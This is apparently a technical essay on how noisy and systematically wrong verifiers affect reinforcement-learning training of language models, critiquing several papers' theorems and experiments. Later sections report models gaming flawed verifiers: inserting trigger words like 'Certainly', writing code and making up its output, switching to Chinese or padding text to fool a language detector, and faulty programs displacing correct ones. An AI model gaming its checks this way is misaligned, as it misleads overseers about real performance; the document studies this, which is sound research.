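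When scores are 0 or 1, the true scores on a task with pass rate p have a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. If a judge's scores have random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error variance is 0.09, so the judge is less noisy than the generator on the 50% task and noisier on the 5% task. The judge is also noisier than the generator if the generator improves to a pass rate of 95%, where the true-score variance is again 0.0475.

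The pass rate must be measured separately for each task. A generator that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an overall pass rate of 50%, but its true scores don't vary within any task. If each task has its own baseline, any random error in the verifier's scores then makes the verifier noisier than the generator.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the same two quantities. For a batch of G outputs on one task, the squared ratio of signal to total noise is at most G times the variance of the scores divided by the variance of the scoring error. Even a small random error can therefore hide the signal on tasks where outputs nearly always get the same true score.

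Verifiers that return only pass or fail need a slightly different calculation. If the unreliable test machine reverses its verdict with probability q, the error variance is q(1 − q) and ρ is 1 − 2q. The generation noise is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and the reversals multiply it by ρ². The verifier is the noisier component when q(1 − q) exceeds (1 − 2q)² p(1 − p). The threshold is a reversal rate of about 15% at a pass rate of 50%, and about 4% at a pass rate of 5%.

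Repairing such a verifier both removes verification noise and raises ρ. When noise dominates, the batch needed for a given gain is proportional to the variance of the verifier's scores divided by ρ². Eliminating a 10% reversal rate reduces that batch by a factor of 1.6 at a pass rate of 50% and by a factor of 4 at 5%. Chojecki's advice is therefore most useful on hard tasks, where correct outputs are rare and false passes can outnumber them.

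These estimates rely on approximations that may not hold. For example, if wrong programs tend to be longer than correct ones, they may also have larger gradients. And in the toy case with two programs and a pass rate of 50%, the subtracted ‖g*‖² can't be neglected, because it cancels the generation noise completely. Any random scoring error would then make the verifier the noisier component.

### A test with a verifier noisier than the generator

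Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) provide a direct check of whether training can succeed with the noisier verifier. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, they trained Qwen3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to write short Python programs, and corrupted the test results in several ways. In their main experiment, they reversed all the results for a group of programs with probability q, and otherwise left the group's results intact.

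The paper doesn't compare the two noises, but its design makes them easy to compare. With the baseline subtracted, reversing all of a group's results reverses the sign of its contribution to the update. If the uncorrupted contribution is h and the results are reversed with probability q, the group's average contribution is (1 − 2q)h, and its variance over the random reversals is 4q(1 − q)‖h‖². The generation noise is at most (1 − 2q)² times the average of ‖h‖². The verifier is therefore noisier than the generator whenever 4q(1 − q) exceeds (1 − 2q)², which happens when q is above about 15%, whatever the pass rate. The verifier's noise is at least 1.8 times the generator's at q = 20%, and at least 5 times at 30%.

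The model scored 0.487 on held-out problems before training and 0.890 after training with correct test results. The average final score was within 1 percentage point of 0.890 at a reversal rate of 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the noise may have lowered the score by nearly 3 points. Even that loss is small beside the 40-point gain from training, and the model achieved most of that gain with a verifier noisier than itself.

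The comparison of the two noises applies to the plain policy-gradient formula. The training also clipped large changes in probability and penalized badly formatted answers, and Plesner and colleagues never reversed that penalty. Neither seems likely to explain a gain of this size at 20% or 30%, where the test results still favored correct answers on average.

### AlphaZero, STaR and unit tests

The other extreme is a verifier with almost no random error. In Chojecki's Corollary 4.10, σ_V² is zero, and a range of safe step sizes exists whenever ρ is positive, however noisy the generator is. Corollary 4.6 already gives such a range for any finite verification noise, so a perfect verifier only widens it.

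Chojecki places several successful systems near this extreme. One is AlphaZero, which learned Go and other board games through self-play. The rules always assign the same winner to a finished game, so he treats verification noise as essentially zero. The result may still be a poor guide to the quality of an early move, because many later moves also affect it. But the later moves come from sampled play, so their variation counts as generation noise.

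AlphaZero also learns to imitate the moves preferred by a search through possible continuations, which is guided by its own network. The game results are exact because the rules determine who won, but the rules don't establish whether the search preferred the best moves, so errors in the search can still enter the update.

STaR teaches a language model to reason by training it on its own written reasoning, keeping only the attempts whose answer matches a known solution. Chojecki treats this filter as nearly noiseless because it always makes the same decision about the same attempt. He says the same about a fixed set of unit tests used to check a coding assistant's programs.

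In all of these systems, the verifier is probably much less noisy than the generator, although Chojecki measures neither noise. Their success doesn't show that this difference is necessary. Their verifiers also have a positive ρ, which matters more. A test suite that passes every program has no verification noise, and so an infinite SNR(V), but its ρ is zero. σ_V² also leaves out the faulty reasoning that STaR's filter accepts when the final answer is right.

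## What is spectral about the condition?

Chojecki calls the variance inequality a "spectral condition". *Spectral* means concerning the eigenvalues of a matrix. A symmetric matrix such as the Hessian, H, has perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches, shrinks or flips a vector. The scaling factors are the eigenvalues, and together they form the spectrum. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature of capability, F, in one of these directions.

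Theorem 4.1 uses little of this. The curvature bound L limits the size of the largest eigenvalue, whatever its direction. The noise enters only through σ_G² and σ_V², which are totals over all directions. The penalty for noise is therefore the same in a direction where F hardly curves as in the most sharply curved one.

### Weighting the noise by curvature

In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki sketches a version that does take direction into account. He collects the noise in a covariance matrix, Σ, which records the variance in each direction and how the noise in different directions varies together. If the generator's noise and the verifier's noise are uncorrelated, Σ is the sum of their two covariance matrices. His expected gain from one step is roughly

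η‖g*‖² − (η²/2) Tr(HΣ)

where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaging the Taylor expansion behind Theorem 4.1, with negligible bias, gives something slightly different:

ηρ‖g*‖² + (η²/2)(ρ² g*ᵀHg* + Tr(HΣ))

Chojecki's formula has a minus sign before the trace instead of a plus. Near a peak of F, the eigenvalues of H are negative, so Tr(HΣ) is negative. A plus sign therefore makes noise harmful, while a minus sign would make it beneficial. Chojecki's formula is correct only if H is the Hessian of −F, but he writes it as the Hessian of F. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) uses the plus sign when expanding the reinforcement learning objective.

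Chojecki's version also implicitly sets ρ to 1 and omits the curvature along the true gradient, g*ᵀHg*. Without the curvature term, the condition would imply that a noise-free update of any length improves the generator, but a long enough step can overshoot the peak. McCandlish and colleagues keep this term in their expansion for a loss.

It is easier to work with C = −H, whose eigenvalues are positive where F curves downward. The corrected gain is then

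ηρ‖g*‖² − (η²/2)(ρ² g*ᵀCg* + Tr(CΣ))

This is exact if the curvature is constant over the step, and otherwise has an error of order η³. Replacing C with L times the identity matrix recovers the guaranteed gain of Theorem 4.1.

### Two verifiers with the same total noise

Let λ_i be the eigenvalue of C in direction i, and σ_i² the variance of the noise along that direction. The trace is then a weighted sum:

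Tr(CΣ) = λ₁σ₁² + λ₂σ₂² + …

Suppose the generator has only two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. As in the earlier worked example, let ρ = 0.8, η = 0.02, L = 10 and the squared gradient be 1, with generation and verification noise of 5 each. The gradient and the generation noise are split equally between the two directions. Verifier A's noise is all in the sharply curved direction, and verifier B's is all in the other.

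| Verifier | Total noise σ_V² | Curvature-weighted noise | Loss caused by verifier noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 | 0.0100 | +0.0003 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | +0.0102 |

The verifiers have the same total noise, but A's noise reduces the expected gain a hundred times as much. Theorem 4.1 gives the same guaranteed gain, −0.00528, for both. At this step size, the expected gain stays positive until verification noise reaches about 5.2 in the sharply curved direction, or about 515 in the other.

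This suggests defining one verifier as "spectrally cleaner" than another if its Tr(CΣ_V) is smaller, which means that it has less noise in the directions where performance is most sensitive. Chojecki says that verification should be "spectrally easier" than generation, but he explains this as a higher effective SNR, which is again a total. The ranking of two verifiers can change during training because C changes with the generator.

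Eigenvalues of C can also be negative. In the toy case with two programs, the pass-rate curve bends upward at p = 0.2, with a curvature of 0.096, so noise there slightly raises the average pass rate, to second order.

Real verifiers have less control than A and B over the directions in which their noise falls. If every score has a random error of the same variance, τ², as in Chojecki's analysis of multiple judges, the covariance of the verification noise is the Fisher information matrix, G, multiplied by τ² and divided by the batch size. The generator determines G, so such a verifier controls only the amount of noise, not its distribution over directions.

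The noise from different verifiers can differ in direction only if their errors vary more on some outputs than on others. A judge that grades short programs consistently and long ones erratically puts most of its noise in the directions that change the probabilities of long programs. But if neither the size of the scoring errors nor the spread of the true scores depends on ∇ log π, the noise from each has nearly the same shape. Their harms are then in the same ratio as their totals, and the earlier comparison of error variance with true-score variance still works.

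### Measuring distance by changes in behaviour

Totals and curvatures also depend on how one measures length in parameter space. Chojecki proposes the Fisher metric, in which the squared length of a small step u is uᵀGu. This is about twice the KL divergence between the generator's output distributions before and after the step. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so length in this metric measures how much the generator's behaviour changes. In the toy case, a small change in θ hardly affects the outputs at p = 0.99, so its squared length there is about a sixteenth of what it is at p = 0.2.

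The metric also changes the direction of steepest ascent. Per unit of behavioural change, that direction is the natural gradient, G⁻¹ times the ordinary gradient. Chojecki notes this, but the policy-gradient update with a perfect verifier still follows the ordinary gradient. If G has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 and the ordinary gradient has equal components in those two directions, the Fisher angle between the update and the natural gradient is 79°. Under the theorem, most of this mismatch would count as bias, even though the verifier is perfect.

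An updater can remove the mismatch by multiplying each update by G⁻¹. Random scoring errors with variance τ² then contribute the same noise, τ²/B, in every direction, so the total noise grows with the number of directions. For pass/fail scores, the squared length of the natural gradient is at most 0.25 however many directions there are, because it cannot exceed the average variance of the true scores within a task. With a billion directions, a batch of 1,000 outputs and τ² = 0.09, SNR(V) is at most about three millionths. Theorem 4.1 would then guarantee improvement only for tiny steps, even if F hardly curved in most of those directions.

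### What researchers have measured

Experience with evolution strategies suggests that bounds based on worst-case curvature can be far too pessimistic. This method adds random changes to a model's parameters, scores each altered copy and moves towards the copies that score well. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a worst-case bound limits the step size to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but training works at 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, 200 to 2,000 times higher. The paper explains that the effect of evenly spread noise depends on the average eigenvalue of the curvature matrix instead of the largest. If the eigenvalues fall off as 1/k², the average over a million directions is under two millionths of the largest. Some of the gap may also arise because the bound comes from a general formula and not a measured eigenvalue.

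Policy-gradient noise need not be spread evenly across directions, and evidence from other kinds of training suggests it could be concentrated where it does the most harm. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) compares gradient noise with the Hessian in small image classifiers. The noise lines up with the Hessian's eigenvectors, and this alignment disappears when the covariance matrix is randomly rotated.

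McCandlish and colleagues provide some support for using totals. Their full noise scale weights both the noise and the gradient by curvature, and they call the assumption that reduces it to total variance "unrealistic". But in their tasks the full and simplified scales usually differed only by a small constant factor, so the average curvature was similar along the noise and the gradient. In such cases the variance inequality would be roughly right with that shared curvature in place of L.

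For language models trained by reinforcement learning, there appears to be no published measurement of how reward noise or policy-gradient noise divides among curvature directions. The nearest results measure totals or use indirect evidence:

- Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, measured the total SNR of each layer's gradient in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. It was much lower under GRPO than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They then tried Muon, an optimizer that gives all the main directions of a weight matrix's update equal size, and accuracy fell to almost zero. They attribute this to amplified noise in the weaker directions, but also note that Muon ignores the specialization of different parts of the network.
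- *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) examines the total change in each weight matrix after training. One direction changes notably more than any other, but it doesn't account for most of the change. The sizes of the rest fall quickly at first and then almost linearly. The paper takes the regular decline as evidence against random noise, but a matrix of purely random numbers can also produce a nearly linear decline.
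- *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that RLVR changes a network's most influential weights less often than chance would predict. The paper uses these weights as a proxy for high curvature because finding the sharply curved directions directly is "computationally prohibitive". If the proxy is sound, the updates may mostly avoid the directions where noise does most harm.

Melo and colleagues show that partial information about curvature can be useful. They use the model's last layer to estimate the curvature along each planned update, and discard tokens that would cause abrupt changes. With a larger step size and smaller batches, GRPO collapsed. Under the same settings, their method matched the accuracy of conventional GRPO with up to 30 times fewer samples, while discarding fewer than 8% of tokens. But the measured curvature combines signal, generation noise and verification noise.

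Engineers could isolate the verifier's share without the full Hessian by scoring the same batch twice and subtracting one update from the other. The difference contains only verification noise, and its average curvature-weighted squared length is 2 Tr(CΣ_V). Comparing updates from different batches in a similar way would give the total for both noises.

### Do weak verifiers preserve style and lose substance?

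Chojecki also describes output quality in spectral terms, suggesting that when SNR(V) is too low, training acts like a filter that removes high frequencies. The generator keeps the grammar, texture and style that a weak verifier can detect, but loses logical consistency and fine detail. He calls this a heuristic and connects it to "AI slop", which he defines as output that the verifier ranks near the top but whose true score is near the bottom.

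Chojecki proposes this mechanism without defining a frequency for text or showing that style and logic correspond to different eigenvectors. Low SNR(V) also doesn't explain why a verifier overlooks logic. The test suite that never tries an empty input has no random error, but it still passes faulty programs because it gives them the same score as correct ones.

Chojecki expects training to drift towards the most varied mixture of outputs that the verifier scores equally. With a KL penalty, however, the best policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among outputs with equal scores, whether those probabilities favour good outputs or bad ones. He also describes extreme slop as nearly identical outputs for many different inputs, which is hard to reconcile with a drift towards maximum variety.

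His numerical test for a "slop regime" needs repair too. It checks whether top-ranked slop makes up at least, say, 10% of *all* outputs, but he describes the result as a share of the verifier's top-ranked outputs. If the top-ranked group is 5% of outputs, the share can never reach 10%, even if every output in the group is bad. Dividing by the size of the group instead would fix this.

The filter analogy has limited support. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which noisy supervision leads models to learn frequent patterns and suppress rare, fine-grained ones. Its own experiment adds noise to supervised fine-tuning and examines how straight the training trajectory is, but doesn't test whether the resulting text keeps its style while its reasoning deteriorates.

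### SPARC's account of missed errors

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) uses eigenvalues to explain a different problem. Language models often correct an error when a user presents it, but miss the same error in their own output. Ken Tsui measured this "blind spot" in 14 open models in 2025 and found an average rate of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%.

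Petrova and Vejsiu's theory, SPARC, concerns a model writing one answer with fixed parameters, so it involves neither training noise nor the curvature of F. It follows the model's hidden state, a vector of internal activations, from token to token. A Jacobian matrix describes how a small change in one state affects the next, and the product of these matrices describes the effect over a whole answer. The spectral radius, r, is the largest absolute value among that product's eigenvalues. They claim in their main theorem that the blind spot occurs exactly when r is at least 1, because the model then amplifies its own errors.

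The proof does not establish this. It assumes that an amplified error is harder to detect, although amplification could make it easier to detect. It also treats a model's own error as a disturbance to the hidden state and a user's error as a fixed input token. But a language model also takes its own earlier tokens as inputs, and apart from markers of who is speaking, the same text produces the same internal states whoever wrote it. The theory also assumes that each token's state is the previous token's state plus a correction, whereas a transformer adds corrections between layers, not between tokens.

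One supporting lemma, that the spectral radius of a product of matrices can't exceed the product of their spectral radii, is also false. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) both have a spectral radius of 0, but their product has a spectral radius of 1.

According to a further theorem, a prompt such as "Wait" works when its effect on the hidden state exceeds (1 − r)/(1 + r), but the proof derives the opposite inequality. Petrova and Vejsiu also call the threshold "vacuous" when r is at least 1, the only case in which their main theorem predicts a blind spot. To explain why "Wait" works, they use r = 0.95, where the main theorem predicts that there is nothing to correct.

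The reported experiments fit the main claim at first sight:

| Text model | Training, as labelled by Petrova and Vejsiu | Estimated r | Blind-spot rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | supervised | 1.31 | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | supervised | 1.22 | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 0.74 | 7.4% |

The label for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B is wrong. DeepSeek made that model by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of its own, so the table doesn't cleanly compare the two training methods. With only four models, any other difference between the first two and the last two would separate them equally well. The theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, so the reported 3.2% prediction error comes from a line fitted to the data.

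The figures themselves are open to doubt. Petrova and Vejsiu give a baseline rate of 64.5% across their four models, but the four rates in the table average 35.7%. The 64.5% matches Tsui's average for 14 other models, and their 6.9% for "Wait" is what remains of that average after the 89.3% reduction he reports. They also describe their improvement over the best competing method as consistent with a "+0.5–2% guideline for theoretical papers", which is an odd standard for a measurement. An independent group would need to reproduce the link between r and the blind spot before anyone could rely on it, even as a correlation.

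## What if the verifier's errors are systematic?

The variance inequality assumes that the bias b in the average update is negligible. Checkers that repeat the same mistakes, like the test suite without an empty-input test, can violate this assumption.

Suppose an update based on one sample has variance σ². If we average B samples, the mean squared distance between the result and the useful part of the update, ρg*, is

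‖b‖² + σ²/B

A larger batch shrinks only the second term. Scoring each output repeatedly doesn't reduce the first term, and Ajalloeian and Stich's bound implies that a smaller step doesn't make the bias less harmful relative to the gain.

To see where the bias comes from, let ε(x, y) be the verifier's average score for an output over many rescorings, minus its true score. The average update is then

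g* + average of ε(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

A fixed test suite has zero verification noise σ_V², so all the harm from its wrong verdicts is in the second term. Chojecki's guarantee for noiseless verifiers doesn't cover this harm, because it also assumes negligible bias.

An error that shifts the score of every answer to a task by the same amount does not change the average update. The damage comes from errors that favour some answers to a task over others.

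### Random errors and Youden's index

For a verifier that accepts or rejects each output, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Youden's index, J, is TPR − FPR. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that accepts a larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

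If the errors are random, the chance of acceptance depends only on whether the output is correct. The verifier's average score for an output with true score S is then

FPR + J·S

because this equals FPR when S is 0 and TPR when S is 1. In the policy-gradient formula, the constant FPR drops out and J multiplies the true gradient, so ρ = J and b = 0. The same linear relation is the starting point for the corrections proposed by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The unreliable test machine from the earlier example has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, so its J is 0.8, which matches the ρ calculated for it.

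The error rates must also be the same for every task. If they differ, each task's gradient is multiplied by its own J, and the average update favours the tasks that the verifier judges well. Each task's contribution still points in the right direction for that task as long as its J is positive.

### Does noise change the result or only the speed?

*Rate or Fate?* applies this idea to a whole training run with GRPO. Its simplest model has one task with one correct and one wrong answer. If w is the probability of the wrong answer, then

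dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

The average policy-gradient update to the generator's single parameter is J·w(1 − w). GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all answers the verifier accepts. The pass rate changes by w(1 − w) per unit of the parameter, which supplies the other factor. The equation describes the average behaviour of large groups of answers and ignores sampling noise.

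Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers die out.
- If J is zero, their share doesn't change on average.
- If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

A task that the model never solves is an exception. In that case, w is 1, so the right-hand side is zero and even a perfect verifier can't start the learning.

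*Rate or Fate?*, a January 2026 preprint, summarizes the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", because noise then changes only the speed of learning. It estimates that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier, but the gap widens as wrong answers become rare. The share of wrong answers, w, eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and otherwise only in proportion to 1/t. For a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, these late-stage formulas imply about 4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier to reduce wrong answers to 1%, and about 14 times as many to reach 0.1%.

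The final pass rate does depend on J if training includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. When J is positive, the pass rate settles between the reference model's pass rate and 100%, and a larger J brings it closer to 100%.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They omitted the KL penalty and reversed test results at random. After 1,410 updates, they measured the pass rate on 594 other problems using the uncorrupted tests. The pass rate before training was 12.8%. The table gives averages over five runs.

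| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction correctly. The experiment is weaker evidence about the final result, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and the preprint leaves open whether they would have caught up. A second experiment, which gives better evidence, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with PPO, an older algorithm that assigns credit to individual tokens. The runs started at about 24%. Those with positive J, including one at 0.3, reached 63–64%, while the run at J = 0 stayed near 21–22% and the run at J = −0.1 fell to 1–3%.

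In the two coding runs at J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The preprint cites the late-stage rates in support, but those predict the opposite, since the faster 1/t² rate holds only if the verifier never rejects a correct program. The early-stage equation explains the result better. At a pass rate of 12.8%, σ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning is about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives.

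The equation doesn't explain the near-total loss at J = −0.1. At any given pass rate, it predicts that this run should move less than a third as fast as either run at J = 0.3. The preprint suggests a possible cause: the model may write longer answers as it gets worse, and the training software gives zero to answers that exceed the length limit. Some correct answers would then fail because of their length, which would be a systematic error in an experiment designed to study random ones.

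### A faulty program that always passes

Suppose the generator can write three programs. One is correct, one crashes on an empty input, and one fails the tests. The test suite always accepts the first two, so its error on the second is systematic. Each program's probability is proportional to the exponential of its own parameter. The average policy-gradient update to each parameter is then the program's probability times the difference between its score and the average score.

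Following these updates in small steps gives the path below:

| Stage | Correct | Crashes on empty input | Fails the tests | Average verifier score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Highest pass rate | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Later | 0.10 | 0.90 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |

At first, the two programs the verifier accepts become more common and the one it rejects becomes rarer, so the true pass rate rises. But the generator writes the crashing program more often than the correct one, so training reinforces it more often. The crashing program eventually replaces the correct one, and the true pass rate falls towards zero while the verifier's score approaches 1.

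J stays positive throughout, but ρ starts at 0.82 and turns negative once the pass rate peaks. Here ρg* is the projection of the average update onto the true gradient g*. At the start, the bias perpendicular to g* is already 1.6 times as long as this projection. The bias has no immediate effect on the pass rate, but it moves the generator to a point where further training lowers the pass rate.

*Rate or Fate?* has the same mechanism in its equations for tasks with several solutions, where the most probable correct solution eventually replaces the other correct ones. A faulty program that always passes the verifier is rewarded as if it were correct, so the solution that remains can be faulty.

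The starting value of J therefore doesn't determine the outcome. If the correct program starts at 0.10 and the crashing one at 0.15, J is 0.83 but the pass rate goes to 0. If they start at 0.30 and 0.25, J is 0.64 but the pass rate goes to 1.

The updater also matters. With the natural gradient, which measures steps by changes in behaviour, the two accepted programs grow at the same relative rate. They keep their initial ratio of 2 to 3, so the pass rate rises steadily and levels off at 0.40. More generally, if each output has its own parameter and the verdicts are fixed, the final pass rate under this updater is the share of accepted outputs that were correct at the start. The verifier's error rates change along the way:

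dFPR/dt = FPR(1 − FPR)

dTPR/dt = TPR(1 − TPR)

Training makes rejected outputs rarer. This removes correct outputs that the verifier wrongly rejects, so systematic false negatives disappear. The only wrong outputs left are those the verifier accepts, so the FPR rises to 1 unless it started at zero. Random errors don't change this way because the verifier doesn't consistently misjudge any particular output.

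### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic verifier errors on real language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check these sums exactly, so the researchers could add errors they designed to a perfect verifier and still track the true pass rate.

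Each run lasted 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 new questions:

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
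| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives delay training, which eventually reaches a similar result to clean training. This fits most of the figures, but OLMo with half its correct answers rejected was still 13.5 points behind the clean run at the end. Only a longer run could show whether it catches up.

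When the verifier accepted near-misses, training plateaued. The FPR had risen to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every answer received the same score and the models had little left to learn from. The true pass rate had also risen by then, probably because getting close to the answer requires much of the same arithmetic as getting it right.

The two trigger words led to different results because the models learned a style of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output.

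The "python" result contradicts the rule that a positive J leads to learning. That verifier accepted every correct answer, so its J could never be negative, but accuracy still collapsed. This could not happen in the idealized case, where each output has its own parameter and training uses the natural gradient. In a real language model, outputs share parameters, so rewarding one answer written in the style of code makes similar answers to other questions more likely.

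Egashira and colleagues saw the same overall patterns with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But they used only one kind of task and designed the errors themselves. Real judge models can have similar weaknesses. Cai and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which judges, including the older GPT-4o, wrongly accepted 35% to 66.8% of answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

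### Why the initial error rate predicts so little

To explain why some triggers cause a plateau and others a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern. For each answer, they subtract the question's average true score from the answer's true score and divide by the standard deviation. The conditional advantage is the average result over the answers that contain the pattern. For example, if the pass rate is 20%, the standard deviation is 0.4. If 30% of the answers containing a phrase are correct, the phrase's conditional advantage is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.25.

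They then trained OLMo with about 60 different verifiers, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. Four examples show the pattern they found:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
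| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. With "reason step by", the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, since the model learned to answer correctly before they could spread.

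The figures imply that J started between roughly 0.86 and 0.95 for all four verifiers, but the final pass rates ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. The natural-gradient formula does no better at separating them. It predicts final pass rates between about 0.6 and 0.85 because it leaves out the effect that rewarding one answer has on others.

Two more experiments contradict the idea that a lower initial error rate is safer. In one, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near-misses on only one side of the true answer instead of both. This lowered the initial FPR but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because training pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. In the other, the verifier rejected every answer in English. It initially rejected nearly all correct answers, so J began near zero, but both models learned to get around the rule and then improved. Qwen answered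 in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

The same verifier can also have different effects on different generators. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the trigger that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But a verifier that accepted near-misses made it collapse at all but the strictest tolerance tested. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them created little pressure to improve.

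Conditional advantage therefore depends on both the verifier and the generator. Engineers can estimate it before training from a sample of outputs, as Egashira and colleagues did with 10,240 answers. But engineers need the true scores of those outputs and must already suspect which patterns the verifier favours.

Making a systematic error less consistent can reduce the damage. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, it was close to normal. Correct answers always scored 1, so they now scored higher on average than wrong answers containing "python".

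### Correcting for known error rates

If engineers know a verifier's error rates, Cai and colleagues offer two ways to correct for them. The backward correction replaces each score V with

(V − FPR)/J

For the unreliable test machine, a pass becomes 1.125 and a fail −0.125. The correct program then averages 1 and the wrong one 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But dividing by a small J greatly increases the variance of the scores.

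The forward correction avoids this division and needs only the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR. It weights accepted outputs by 1 − TPR and rejected outputs by −TPR. The average update is then J times the true gradient.

In the plain policy-gradient formula, random errors leave the average direction of the update correct, and neither correction changes it. The backward correction subtracts a constant and divides by J, which has the same effect as a baseline and a larger step. The forward correction's weights equal V − TPR, so it only subtracts a baseline.

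The corrections can still affect training through the noise and the relative weight of different tasks. GRPO's normalization would cancel the backward correction, so Cai and colleagues apply both corrections in place of the normalized scores. They report that both improve results on mathematics benchmarks and that the forward correction is more stable under heavy noise.

No correction of this kind can distinguish two outputs that always receive the same verdict. In the example with three programs, the initial FPR is 0.375 and J is 0.625. The backward correction gives the failing program a score of −0.6 and both the correct program and the crashing one a score of 1. Separating those two requires new information, such as a test with an empty input.

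If the errors are systematic, the error rates also change during training. Cai and colleagues update their estimate of the false-negative rate by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second verifier. This can track false negatives but not false positives, because they don't recheck accepted answers. If the false-positive rate approaches 1, J approaches zero and the backward correction fails.

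Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on the output, but they report that both corrections still helped in tests with such errors. This finding is compatible with the results of Egashira and colleagues, because the harm depends on which outputs the verifier wrongly accepts and how easily the generator learns to produce them.

### Does ρ decline as training continues?

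Chojecki discusses this problem under the name "Goodhart drift", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. As the generator learns to score well with the verifier, it may exploit the verifier's mistakes, so he expects ρ to fall:

dρ/dt ≈ −γ ‖dθ/dt‖

Here θ stands for all the generator's parameters and γ is a positive constant. ρ falls by γ for each unit of distance that training moves the parameters. Chojecki presents this as a heuristic and doesn't derive it or estimate γ.

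He then asks how far ρ can fall before the variance inequality no longer guarantees improvement. If ρ is small enough to ignore the ρ² term, the critical value is

ρ_crit ≈ ηL(σ_G² + σ_V²) / (2‖g*‖²)

For the cleaner verifier in the earlier example, with a step size of 0.02, this gives 0.70. Including the ρ² term raises it to 0.76, only slightly below the example's ρ of 0.8, so a small decline in ρ would end the guarantee.

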